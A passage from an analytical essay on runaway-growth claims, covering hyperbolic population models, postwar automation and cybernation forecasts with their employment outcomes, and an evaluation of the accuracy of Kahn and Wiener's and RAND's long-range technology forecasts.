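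He found the straight line, but only for about three centuries. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew exponentially but very slowly, taking some 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. Growth then became mildly super-exponential. Around 1700 it switched to a much steeper hyperbolic path, following 1/(t₀ − t), and the line from that period reaches zero in 2030. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, tested growth rates instead of totals and likewise dated the modern hyperbolic stretch from about 1680 to 1966. They first smoothed their population data numerically, which is a reason for some caution about how neat their lines look. Both studies still date the start of the modern acceleration to around the end of the seventeenth century, so von Foerster and colleagues were wrong to treat two millennia as one process.

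Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. In his version of the loop, people extract fuel, which supports more people. As evidence, he shows that carbon dioxide in the air rose linearly with population between 1700 and 2000. That fits his account, but it would also fit if something else, such as scientific knowledge, raised both.

Yakovenko's plotted line bends away from zero after 2000, so he replaced t₀ − t in the formula with √((t₀ − t)² + τ²), which never reaches zero. He found that τ = 32 years fitted best. The new formula gives a peak rather than a singularity, with population reaching 8.23 billion in 2030 and falling to 5.82 billion by 2062.

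The UN instead projects that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (UN News, 2024). It gives an 80% probability that the peak will come within this century, up from around 30% a decade earlier. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fall in between, with a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056.

Yakovenko is right that official forecasts have been moving towards an earlier peak, but his own numbers already fit the data poorly. Population had passed 8.23 billion by 2026 and was still growing by around 70 million a year. His curve also puts the fastest percentage growth in 1998, at about 1.6%, when the real maximum was higher and came about three decades earlier. The curve falls as steeply as it rose because its formula is symmetrical and doesn't account for people's ages. The UN's method tracks each age group, and so allows for the many young people who have yet to have children.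 Yakovenko concedes that the peak might come a decade or two later than he predicts, but says this would not alter his main findings.

### A singularity in 2052

Johansen and Sornette published a later date, 2052 ± 10, which has not yet passed. They let the exponent vary and added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches, a pattern they had fitted to stock-market bubbles. Their best fit to world population gave 2056. They then dropped some of the earliest or latest data points, refitted the curve, and took the range 2052 ± 10 from the results.

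That margin looks too narrow because it leaves out the refit that used data only up to 1970, which gave a clearly different answer, and a second solution for the full data, which put the singularity in 2079. A curve without the oscillations gave 2078.

A separate fit to the Dow Jones share index gave a date of 2053, and the agreement impressed the authors. The fit also predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. The forecast was respectable given a starting level of 11,000, but the index reached those levels late, although the theory required it to accelerate.

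Johansen and Sornette predict an abrupt change of regime in 2052, but they do not expect anything to become infinite. They count the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as the beginning of this change. The new regime might be a severe recession on a dying planet, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, or the settlement of other planets. Because the forecast allows such different outcomes, it will be hard to prove wrong even in 2062.

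### Kremer's model, and machines in place of people

The economist Michael Kremer gave technology its own variable in 1993. Johansen and Sornette set out his simplest model, in which A is technology, L is population and B is a constant:

- Each person has an equal chance of discovering something, and new ideas build on old ones, so dA/dt = BLA. The growth rate of technology is then BL, proportional to population.
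- Better technology raises output, but population grows until output per person is back at subsistence level. Population therefore rises as a fixed power of technology, and its growth rate is a fixed multiple of BL.

Together these give dL/dt proportional to L², which is the doomsday equation with k = 1. Kremer's version has the advantage that each half can be tested separately. In his data, which reach back to one million BC, population growth rates rise roughly in proportion to population for most of history.

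Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By the time Europeans reconnected them, technology had advanced furthest in the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This is better evidence than any fit to total world population that more people produce more ideas. But there are only a few cases, and the regions differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals their people could domesticate.

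The second assumption stopped holding with the demographic transition, and Kremer built a fuller version of the model in which population growth slows once people are rich. Technology then kept improving because a growing share of people became researchers, but extra output no longer automatically led to more people.

Tom Davidson argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, that AI could supply those minds. If AI systems can do research, a richer economy can build more of them, regardless of how many children people have. More output would once again lead to more sources of ideas, without the twenty years it takes to raise a person.

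Johansen and Sornette had worked out the mathematics of a similar case in 2001, without mentioning AI. They held population fixed and let capital K, meaning machines and equipment, take part in research:

dA/dt = bA^θK^β

dK/dt = aA^(1−α)K^α

Here a and b are constants, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in producing goods. Both A and K reach a singularity if θ + β is greater than 1, even when neither could do so alone. Charles Jones's model has the same condition in different notation. It requires β, the contribution of extra research capacity, to exceed 1 − θ, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

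Some economists doubt that the restored loop would run away. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that the tasks hardest to improve can hold back the whole economy, however cheap everything else becomes. If research still needs a few tasks that only people can do, the number of people will continue to limit how fast it advances.

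Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find the population record reassuring. They propose human population growth as a model for the growth of AI and conclude that general constraints on the system can prevent a singularity in both. The comparison is weak as it stands, because population growth slowed when parents chose to have fewer children, and AI growth doesn't depend on that choice.

In the equations with capital, the closest equivalent to the birth rate is the share of output that people reinvest. Johansen and Sornette assume that this share stays constant, much as Kremer's simplest model assumes that population grows with every gain in output. The owners of AI systems might keep reinvesting for longer than parents kept having large families, because they expect a profit. But they could still choose to reinvest less, and the 1960 formula failed because people chose to have smaller families, which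 it did not allow for.

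## Factories that would run themselves: automation and cybernation, 1946 to 1966

After the Second World War, engineers and social critics who wrote about automatic factories described a feedback loop that did not need a growing population. Sensors and computers would control the machines, so a plant could run with a handful of workers. Its output would be cheap, the profits would pay for more automation, and rival firms would have to automate too or go out of business. By the early 1960s, many American writers expected this loop to leave much of the workforce without jobs.

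### Two kinds of feedback

Engineers already used the word "feedback" in a different sense, for systems that correct their own errors. Hamilton (1997), in a history of British automation, divides a feedback control system into three parts: a sensor that takes a measurement, a control unit that compares it with the desired value, and a device, such as a motor or heater, that reduces the difference. J. McFarlane Gray's steering gear for the steamship *Great Eastern* worked this way in 1866, moving the rudder until its position matched the one the pilot had set.

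Feedback control keeps a quantity at a level somebody has set, so a refinery with thousands of automatic valves may produce the same amount of petrol every year. Automation can drive its own growth only if its owners keep investing the proceeds in more of it or the plants improve their own design.

Most forecasters of the period relied on factory owners to drive automation, and claimed only that machines would displace labour quickly. The stronger claim was that automatic plants would design and build further automatic plants, each better than the last. Michael (1962), the social scientist who coined the word "cybernation" for production by computers and automatic machinery, came close to this claim in his pamphlet *Cybernation*. He wrote that computers were cheap largely because automated methods produced them. He also thought that much scientific research was routine work by mediocre people,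 and that a first-rate scientist would eventually get further with more push-buttons than with more assistants. But he used these observations to predict unemployment, and did not argue that technology would advance ever faster. I. J. Good was making that argument in the same years, about machines that design machines.

The weak claim could not have produced a runaway even if it had fully come true. In 1964 about 30% of American wage and salary workers outside farming worked in manufacturing. If machines had taken over all those jobs, the other 70% of workers could have produced the same total output, a gain of 43% in output per worker. Spread over twenty years, that would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This would be a very large change, but it would end once there were no factory jobs left to automate.

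### Machines without men

In November 1946 the business magazine *Fortune* published "Machines Without Men", a proposal by two Canadian radar researchers, E. W. Leaver and J. J. Brown. In their plan, as Noble recounts in *Forces of Production*, someone would use an ordinary blueprint to list the operations a part needed, and a computer would turn the list into commands for machine tools, conveyors and "hand-arm machines", now known as industrial robots. These machines would make, inspect, assemble and pack the product. The only people left would be managers to decide what to make and a technical staff to carry out their decisions.

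Largely automatic factories already existed. A. O. Smith's plant in Milwaukee, which Noble dates to 1920, turned flat steel into car frames, and Time reported three decades later that 75 men could make 10,000 frames a day there. But the plant made only one product. Leaver and Brown wanted machines that could switch products quickly, so that a firm would risk less money on equipment with a single use. They thought the necessary electronics were already available and reasonably efficient. They acknowledged that automatic factories might cause waves of temporary unemployment.

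The British engineer John Sargrove built a less ambitious automatic factory the next year. His machine made radio circuits by spraying metal, graphite and lacquer onto a board, and it checked its own work with photoelectric cells. He designed it to make a board every 40 seconds and reckoned it did the work of 600 technicians. Hamilton found that it never ran for more than a few minutes and made fewer than a hundred boards. Workers had to correct the sprayed resistors by hand, large orders from India and China fell through, and the money ran out. The machine also could not be adapted to make a radio that would have sold better.

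The consultant John Diebold nevertheless praised Sargrove's machine in *Automation* (1952) for how easily it could change products. Hamilton doubts that he had read its description thoroughly. Diebold argued more soundly that manufacturers should rethink the whole production process instead of replacing workers one task at a time. Michael's example was the electronics industry, which automated wiring mainly by adopting printed circuits that eliminated most of the wires. Sargrove's basic idea therefore outlasted his machine, but engineers had to rethink the process themselves for each new product.

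### Forecasts of an economy without work

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), guessed that the new machines would take ten to twenty years to become established. He expected unemployment worse than in the Depression of the 1930s. Hamilton calls his predictions alarmist. Time's *Come the Revolution* reported a forecast by Gulick that intelligent machines would replace some 7.5 million workers in ten years. Although no one knew enough to be so precise, Gulick thought the machines would be able to replace 78.4% of the men in larger factories.

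Michael expected that within twenty years, by about 1982, machines outside the laboratory would be as good at original thinking as most "middle-level people" whose jobs required it. He predicted that growing numbers of middle managers would lose their jobs, and he doubted that service work would absorb displaced factory workers, because machines were taking over services too. He noted that the US Census Bureau had needed 4,100 statisticians for its tabulations in 1950 but only fifty in 1960. *Cybernation*, a review of Michael's pamphlet in Dissent, went further and suggested that industrial workers might soon have no hours of work at all.

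In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on cybernation, nuclear weapons and civil rights. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Robert Heilbroner and the student activist Tom Hayden. They argued that machines were breaking the link between jobs and incomes, and that the government should therefore guarantee everyone an adequate income.

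In the memorandum, the committee reported that output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, and it expected this growth to speed up further. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%, and the committee put the true number of people who wanted work at over 8 million, twice the official count. It predicted "no significant job creation" in the private sector in the coming years if cybernation spread through services as many authorities expected. Two signatories, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, went further, arguing that machines would fill any new conventional jobs.

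Ten years earlier, the National Association of Manufacturers had forecast the opposite in *Calling All Jobs* (1954), predicting more efficient machines and more jobs by 1975. The association had an obvious interest in this forecast and supported it with little more than the history of industry, but the number of employed Americans did rise by more than 25 million between 1954 and 1975.

### Simon's twenty years

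In 1960 the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon made the best-known forecast of the period, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early AI forecasts, points out that the surrounding passage is much less dramatic. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs involving rough and varied surroundings, some kinds of unstructured problem-solving, and face-to-face service. He thought they would do less of an organisation's daily work and more to maintain the system that did it.

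Comparative advantage depends on what each worker or machine gives up by doing one task rather than another. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or repair two pipes, while a person can process five invoices or repair one pipe. The machine is better at both tasks. But it gives up 50 invoices for each pipe it repairs, and the person gives up only five, so it makes sense for the machine to process invoices and the person to repair pipes. This holds only while machines are scarce. If another machine costs very little, the firm can buy one for the pipes as well, and a person can compete only by accepting a very low wage.

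Muehlhauser thinks the passage makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI. But even if machines could do everything, as in the example, comparative advantage would still divide the work between people and machines, so the context softens Simon's forecast about jobs but not his forecast about what machines could do. The forecast about machines was badly wrong for 1980, when robots could not reliably pick a part out of a jumbled bin. His forecast about jobs was much more accurate, since people still did most of the repair work, construction, personal services and upkeep of automatic equipment.

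### The commission's answer

Congress responded to the alarm in August 1964 by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of IBM. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), they rejected the view that a glut of productivity would soon make paid work obsolete. They found that technological change had sped up, but that "a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress has not occurred", and they did not expect one in the following decade.

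Output per hour in the private economy grew by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Much of this acceleration came from farming. Outside farming, the rate rose only from 2% to 2.5%.

The commission also explained why faster productivity growth need not raise unemployment. To keep the unemployment rate steady, output has to grow at the rate of productivity growth plus labour force growth, minus any fall in working hours. For the coming years the commission expected productivity to grow by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, with hours falling by perhaps 0.3% or 0.4%. The economy would therefore have to grow by more than 4% a year, which it had rarely done for long. Unemployment had risen between 1953 and 1960 because output grew by only 2.4% a year, and growth 0.4 percentage points higher would have prevented the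 rise. The commission blamed government for allowing demand to grow too slowly.

Recent events supported this diagnosis. After tax cuts and other measures to raise demand, unemployment fell from 5.1% when Congress created the commission to 4.0% when it reported. The Triple Revolution committee could have replied that military spending was hiding the problem. The Vietnam War was expanding, and the committee's memorandum had already said that unemployment would be several times higher without defence and space programmes. But that argument does not hold over a longer period. Military spending fell from about 9% of US output in 1968 to about 3% in 2000, when unemployment was again 4%.

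In a study for the commission, Frank Lynn examined twenty major innovations and found that the average time from basic discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 24 years between the wars and 14 years after 1945. Runaway acceleration would require this kind of shortening. But consumer products took 20 years on average and industrial ones 34, so a shift towards consumer products could explain part of the trend, and twenty cases are too few to tell. Edwin Mansfield studied how quickly firms copied twelve innovations in four industries and found only a slight and unclear tendency for them to spread faster than before.

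### Employment and productivity after the forecasts

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Wiener, 1950: unemployment worse than the 1930s within 10 to 20 years | 5.5% in 1960 and 4.9% in 1970, against about 25% in 1933 |
| Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964: productivity growth will speed up | About 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, then 1.4% a year from 1973 to 1990 (business outside farming) |
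| Same memorandum: little or no new private employment | Private jobs outside farming rose from 48.6 million in 1964 to about 58 million in 1969 |
| National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, 1966: 88.7 million people in work in 1975, if unemployment is 3% | 85.8 million, with unemployment at 8.5% |
| Same report: 19.7 million factory jobs in 1975 | About 18.3 million in that recession year, after about 20 million in 1973 |

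The productivity figures are the strongest evidence against the alarm. If machines had been replacing people faster and faster, growth in output per hour would have accelerated too. Instead, productivity growth fell by half in the 1970s, as computers were spreading through industry. It recovered to between 2% and 3% a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s and then slowed again, so the continuing acceleration predicted in the memorandum did not appear in any later period.

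Judging Michael's forecast by unemployment alone would be misleading. Unemployment averaged 9.7% in 1982, twenty years after his pamphlet and the highest annual rate since the Depression. But the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation, productivity was growing slowly, and unemployment was back to 5.3% by 1989. Michael correctly predicted several machines, including one that could identify fingerprints, which the FBI had by the end of the 1970s. He also expected automation to eliminate bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of their routine work, but banks employed more tellers in 2000 than in 1970, partly because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The number of tellers fell substantially only later.

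The Triple Revolution committee was partly right that some people would leave the workforce for good. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who have a job or are looking for one has fallen from about 97% in the mid-1960s to about 89%. Economists disagree about how much of this decline machines caused. But the share for all adults rose from 59% in 1964 to 67% in 2000, mainly because many more women took paid jobs. The committee also wrote that black unemployment could not be expected to drop substantially. The nonwhite rate fell from 9.8% in 1964 to 6.4% in 1969, but remained about twice the white rate.

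### Where machines did displace workers

Oil refining came closest to the forecasts. Liquids and gases flow through pipes from one operation to the next, so a refinery does not need machines to pick up, turn and position its product. In 1959 Texaco's refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, came under digital computer control, and by 1964 American refineries had installed or ordered about a hundred such computers. According to figures Noble cites, the industry's productivity rose by roughly 250% between 1947 and 1966, while the number of production workers fell by 31%.

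Automation also weakened the refinery workers' union. During a 1962 strike, Shell's supervisors kept its Houston refinery running near full capacity, and the union had to accept the loss of 433 jobs. Humble Oil's refinery at Baytown, Texas, cut its workforce from 6,752 in 1948 to 3,816 in 1962, and 38% of the workers it displaced became long-term unemployed. The forecasters were right that some groups would suffer badly, even though the national unemployment rate soon fell.

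Farming lost far more workers. The commission reported that the number of American farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Farm productivity had been growing by 5.7% a year and farm output by only 1.4%, because people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper. In chemicals, output grew faster than productivity, so employment rose despite heavy automation. The weak claim left out demand, but predicting how many jobs an industry will lose requires knowing how demand will respond as well as how quickly machines can replace workers.

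Manufacturing employment eventually fell, as farm employment had, but much later than the forecasters expected. American factory employment did not peak until 1979, at about 19.5 million on current definitions, which exclude some jobs the commission counted. It was still 17.3 million in 2000, fell to about 11.5 million in early 2010, and was about 12.7 million in 2025. Manufacturing's share of jobs outside farming dropped from about 22% in 1979 to 8% in 2025. Even the steep fall between 2000 and 2010 was smaller than the 7.5 million Gulick expected in ten years, though his figure included office workers and replaced workers who would find other jobs in the same industry. Competition from imports, especially from China, also caused part of the decline after 2000.

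### Numerical control, robots and dark factories

Leaver and Brown correctly identified the main components of a flexible automatic factory but overestimated how ready those components were. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal according to coded instructions on a tape, in 1952. Three decades later, only about one in twenty machine tools in American metalworking plants used numerical control. The technology spread widely once microprocessors made the controls cheap.

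Industrial robots took even longer to spread. General Motors installed the first one in 1961, and in the early 1980s American factories still had only several thousand. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million in use worldwide at the end of 2024, more than 2 million of them in China. In 2023 the world average was 162 robots per 10,000 factory employees, or about one for every 62. South Korea, the most automated country, had roughly one for every ten.

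The number of factory robots has grown, but without runaway acceleration. Factories installed about 526,000 robots in 2021 and 542,000 in 2024, so the total kept rising while the number added each year barely changed. If earnings and labor from existing robots had gone into making more robots in a strong feedback loop, yearly installations should have risen with the total.

A few plants now look much like the 1946 proposal. Manufacturers call them "dark factories" because they can run with the lights off. Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 that, according to the company, makes about one phone a second around the clock with almost no production workers. More commonly, a machine shop runs unattended only at night or between shifts, and workers remove the finished parts and set up the next batch when they return.

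### The steps that people kept

Setting up the next batch was not automated in the 1950s either. Michael described an automatic lathe that measured each part, corrected for wear and replaced its own blunt tools. It could run for five to eight hours with only an occasional check, but people had to choose the next part and work out how to make it. Numerical control allowed a machine to switch products by loading new instructions, but a programmer had to write and test them.

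Maintenance and installation also needed people, and often more highly trained ones. The *Oil and Gas Journal* observed that companies that justified refinery computers by the wages they would save were almost always wrong, because a plant that cut operators needed at least as many additional technical staff. The early computers only printed advice, which operators then carried out. Later ones moved the valves themselves, but were hard to adapt when the plant changed. Some set off so many alarms that operators ignored them and missed the important ones. By the mid-1950s people were already talking about machines that would repair themselves or add parts to themselves, but hardly anyone was working on either.

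The claim that automation would accelerate itself depended above all on automating design, and engineers still had to design the next factory. Automatic factories had a large effect on production, but they contributed to research mostly indirectly, by making instruments and computers cheaper.

Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has used robots to build robots since 2001, in a plant near Mount Fuji that can run unattended for up to 30 days. Part of the strong claim has therefore come true, since machines there make more machines of their own kind. But Fanuc's engineers design the robots, so running the line faster produces more of them without speeding up the design of the next model.

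## The technology forecasts of the late 1960s, checked against the year 2000

While Americans were still arguing about automation, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a Commission on the Year 2000, chaired by Daniel Bell, who also sat on the national automation commission. The Academy's commission asked Herman Kahn, one of its thirty members, to list likely and possible developments for the others to work from. Kahn had become well known as a nuclear strategist at the research organisation RAND and had co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. He and his colleague Anthony Wiener published the result in 1967 as *The Year 2000*. The book covers many fields, so it can be used to check whether technological progress sped up as a whole or only in part.

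### A trend, and three lists

*The Next Thirty-Three Years* (Kahn and Wiener, 1967), an article based on the same work, described a "multifold trend" in Western society with thirteen strands, including growing scientific knowledge, organised research and development, population growth and an "increasing tempo of change". Kahn and Wiener thought the strands were very likely to continue until 2000, though some might level off. They expected social change in the rich societies of the future to have a doubling time of three to thirty years, but did not say how to measure it.

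Kahn and Wiener did not explain which strand would speed up which, so their forecast contains no feedback loop to grade. They expected change to quicken, but did not predict runaway progress. Their technology forecasts are easier to check, and came in three lists:

- 100 innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". They ranged from two-way pocket phones and the general use of cybernation to programmed dreams and artificial moons for lighting large areas at night.
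- 25 less likely but important possibilities, including "true" artificial intelligence. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five".
- 10 radical possibilities, such as antigravity and interstellar travel, which they did not expect by 2000 and perhaps not ever.

They included the last fifty of the 100 innovations partly to show how easily anyone could compile such a list.

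Kahn and Wiener also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict "any particular aspect of the future". Most of it consists of scenarios built around what they called a surprise-free projection, which continues current trends without wars, depressions or other shocks. They warned that such a projection could be the most probable of a thousand possible futures and still have a probability well below one in a hundred. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes the disclaimer to cover these scenarios but not the lists. That seems right, because Kahn and Wiener gave betting odds for the lists, which suggests they meant them as predictions.

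### Albright's eight judges

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities grade the 100 innovations independently. A score of 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong, and 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

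| Best rated | Worst rated |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many uses for lasers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

The averaging rule could produce odd results. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and one gave it a 3, it failed, although seven of the eight thought it had come true. If four gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, it passed, although half thought it had not come true. The judges may also have marked some forecasts down because they seemed foolish. The item about nuclear explosives, for example, was not entirely wrong, since the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes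 between 1965 and 1988, including some to put out gas-well fires and create underground storage.

The futurist Andy Hines was surprised by the low score and graded the list himself, but he reached a similar total. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. He noted that such verdicts often depend on fine points of wording and interpretation.

Albright's most useful result was how accuracy differed by field. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate. Half or fewer were accurate in each of the other eight fields, which the Bell Labs abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* lists as infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. Roughly a fifth of the 100 forecasts concern computers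 or communication, so the share of accurate forecasts among the rest must have been little more than a third.

### Why computing did better

Albright attributes the gap to trends that forecasters could already see in 1967. Components for computers and communication equipment were getting steadily better and cheaper, so applications that were then too expensive would become affordable if the trend continued. He also describes a feedback loop in which cheaper components make it cheaper to innovate, more people can then experiment and learn, and their contributions keep the trend going. People were still a necessary part of this loop, as they were in the chip industry's research.

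The number of transistors on a chip has grown at a long-run rate of 35% a year, which compounds to about 20,000-fold in 33 years. An improvement of that size overcomes most engineering obstacles. To predict the pocket phone, Kahn and Wiener needed to know only that its parts would become small and cheap enough, not how it would work. There was no comparable trend towards human hibernation or personal flying platforms.

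The successful computing forecasts were not independent, so the sixteen or so hits are closer to one very good forecast than to sixteen. Pocket phones, computerised banking and cheap video recording all depended on better electronics. If electronics had stopped improving in 1970, most of these forecasts would have failed together.

The computing forecasts may have been more accurate partly because they were easier to get right. Large companies already used computers in 1967, and "pervasive business use" required only that more of them do so. But Fye (2013) also found, in a separate sample, that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than those about other technologies, though nothing in the data explained why.

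*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), the study Open Philanthropy commissioned, offers some support for Albright's emphasis on trends. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16%. However, all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single document, the 1964 RAND study, and many of the trend forecasts concerned population, which changes slowly.

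Albright's account fits some later events too. Kahn and Wiener expected storage batteries to power ground transport, but in 2000 almost all cars still burned petrol or diesel. Then lithium-ion batteries became about 90% cheaper within fifteen years, and by 2024 more than a fifth of new cars worldwide were electric. Other predicted technologies arrived late without such a long fall in costs. Weight-loss drugs that work well for many people came into wide use in the 2020s, and SpaceX first reused an orbital rocket booster in 2017. The lack of a cost trend in 1967 was therefore a good reason to doubt a forecast's date, but a weaker reason to doubt that the technology would ever arrive.

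### How confident were Kahn and Wiener?

Kahn and Wiener introduced the 100 innovations by writing that, for each one, "a responsible opinion" could be found arguing that it was very likely to succeed before 2000, usually long before. They added that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser considers two readings of this sentence.

Their forecast can be read as expecting 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to occur. A weaker reading is that they agreed 90 to 95 of the innovations each had a great likelihood of occurring, which might mean a probability anywhere from 65% to 90%.

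Muehlhauser favours the strong reading because of the second list, whose 25 items were rated as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range covers odds from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, or probabilities from about 17% to 83%. Kahn and Wiener called these items substantially less likely than the first hundred, so each of the hundred should have had a probability above 83%.

| Interpretation | Successes to expect | Albright's count |
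|---|---|---|
| 90–95% of the innovations would occur | 90 to 95 | about 45 |
| Every innovation was more likely than any on the second list | more than 83 | about 45 |
| 90–95% of them had a 65–90% chance each | roughly 60 to 85, plus a few from the rest | about 45 |

The argument from the second list is good but not conclusive. It assumes that Kahn and Wiener compared the lists item by item, but they may have meant only that the second list was less likely on the whole. Their wording also varied. In the 1967 article they wrote that the hundred innovations would "almost certainly" occur, then put them under a heading that called them only "likely".

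Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on every reading. On the strong reading, they did much worse than ordinary people in calibration tests, who are right about 70% to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure of their answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question. Even if all of Hines's near misses counted as successes, the total would be 74.

On the softer reading, each of the 100 forecasts had a 65% chance of coming true, which makes bad luck a more plausible explanation for the score of 45. Economic growth slowed in the 1970s and governments lost interest in large space and nuclear projects, so many forecasts could fail for the same reason. If the forecasts had been independent, a score of 45 would have been extraordinarily unlikely.

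The forecasters' confidence was about right for computing, where 80% of their predictions succeeded, a reasonable rate for events they called "very likely". But they were just as confident about hibernation, missile defence and undersea colonies, and there they were wrong. They would have done much better if they had used the information available in 1967 to give high probabilities only where performance and cost were already improving steadily.

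### RAND's panels of experts

Kahn and Wiener relied largely on the judgement of their own institute. Three years earlier, Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, had tried to combine the opinions of many experts. They used Delphi, a RAND technique in which experts answer questionnaires separately, learn what the group thinks and answer again. Keeping the experts apart was supposed to reduce the influence of persuasive speakers and prominent colleagues.

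Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 replied to at least one questionnaire. More than half were RAND staff or consultants. They formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. The science panel's went as follows:

1. The experts proposed inventions and discoveries that were both needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the replies into 49 items.
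2. For each item, the experts divided their probabilities among several periods. From these, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave the item a 50% chance. They then took the median of those years, and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers.
3. They reported where the panel roughly agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. They also reworded some unclear items.
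4. They sent round the majority view along with the minority's reasons, and asked for final estimates.

The first questionnaire for the science panel included the statement that the pace of innovation had been "steadily increasing" and that inventions were reaching use sooner. Experts who then predicted rapid progress were partly repeating an assumption in the question.

Opinions converged on the questions that the panels on science, automation, space and weapons answered more than once. The final range between the quartiles was typically about five-eighths of the original. Gordon and Helmer admitted that clearer wording and changes in the panels' membership might explain some of this. Agreement also does not make a forecast accurate. A later RAND assessment of the Delphi technique found that experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable answers, and argued that the procedure could produce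 agreement through group pressure.

### The machine with an IQ above 150

The automation panel's forecasts for machine intelligence converged, but the question changed between rounds. Gordon and Helmer first asked it in loose terms, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then specified a machine that could comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150, which brought the median to 1995. In the last round, they explained that "comprehend" meant answering questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the quartiles narrowed to 1984 and 2000.

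Muehlhauser's complaint about the vague phrase "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" applies to Gordon and Helmer's summary of the world in 2000, which left out the details. The question the panel answered was specific enough to score. No machine in 1990 or 2000 came close to meeting the forecast. Language models became able to take an IQ test in ordinary English only in the 2020s, about thirty years after the panel's median date.

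| Forecast by the automation panel | Median date (quartiles where given) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | Between 1974 and 1979 | Common for major languages by the late 2010s |
| Office and service automation displaces 25% of the workforce | Between 1974 and 1979 | US employment grew by about 12 million in those years |
| Widespread automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 (1977–1997) | Partly true by the 1990s, when software set air fares and reordered stock, but people still did national planning |
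| Machine understands IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 (1984–2000) | Not before the 2020s |
| Direct link between brain and computer extends human intelligence | 2010 (1985–2600) | Implants help some paralysed people use computers, but do not make people more intelligent |

The panel's uncertainty about the IQ machine was also unusually small. Gordon and Helmer found that when an event's median date was x years away, the quartiles typically fell at about two-thirds of x and five-thirds of x. For an event 26 years ahead, that would give a range from about 1981 to 2007. The date by which experts were 90% confident an event would happen also tended to be 1.8 times as far away as their 50% date. For the IQ machine, that ratio gives a 90% date of about 2011, which was still too early.

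Across the whole study, Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the predicted interval on either side of the date. About one in six of the 61 forecasts she could check succeeded. *The Year 2000* did better under her rules, with 12 successes out of 32. An event that came much too early counted as a failure, as with the deep-space antennas. Some of the RAND forecasts described things that already existed in 1964, such as light rocket weapons for soldiers.

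*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own review of the study, is more favorable. It lists artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automated translation among the predictions that came true. This counts predictions as correct even if the events came decades late, and oral contraceptives were already on sale in the United States when the panel met. Bauman also points out one large underestimate. The population panel expected 8 billion people in 2100, but the world had 7.8 billion by 2020. For 2000, the panel forecast 5.1 billion and the doomsday equation gave 7.0 billion, while the actual figure was about 6.2 billion. The panel expected growth to slow, and its error was slightly larger than that of the equation, which assumed growth would keep accelerating.

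### Progress that did not spread

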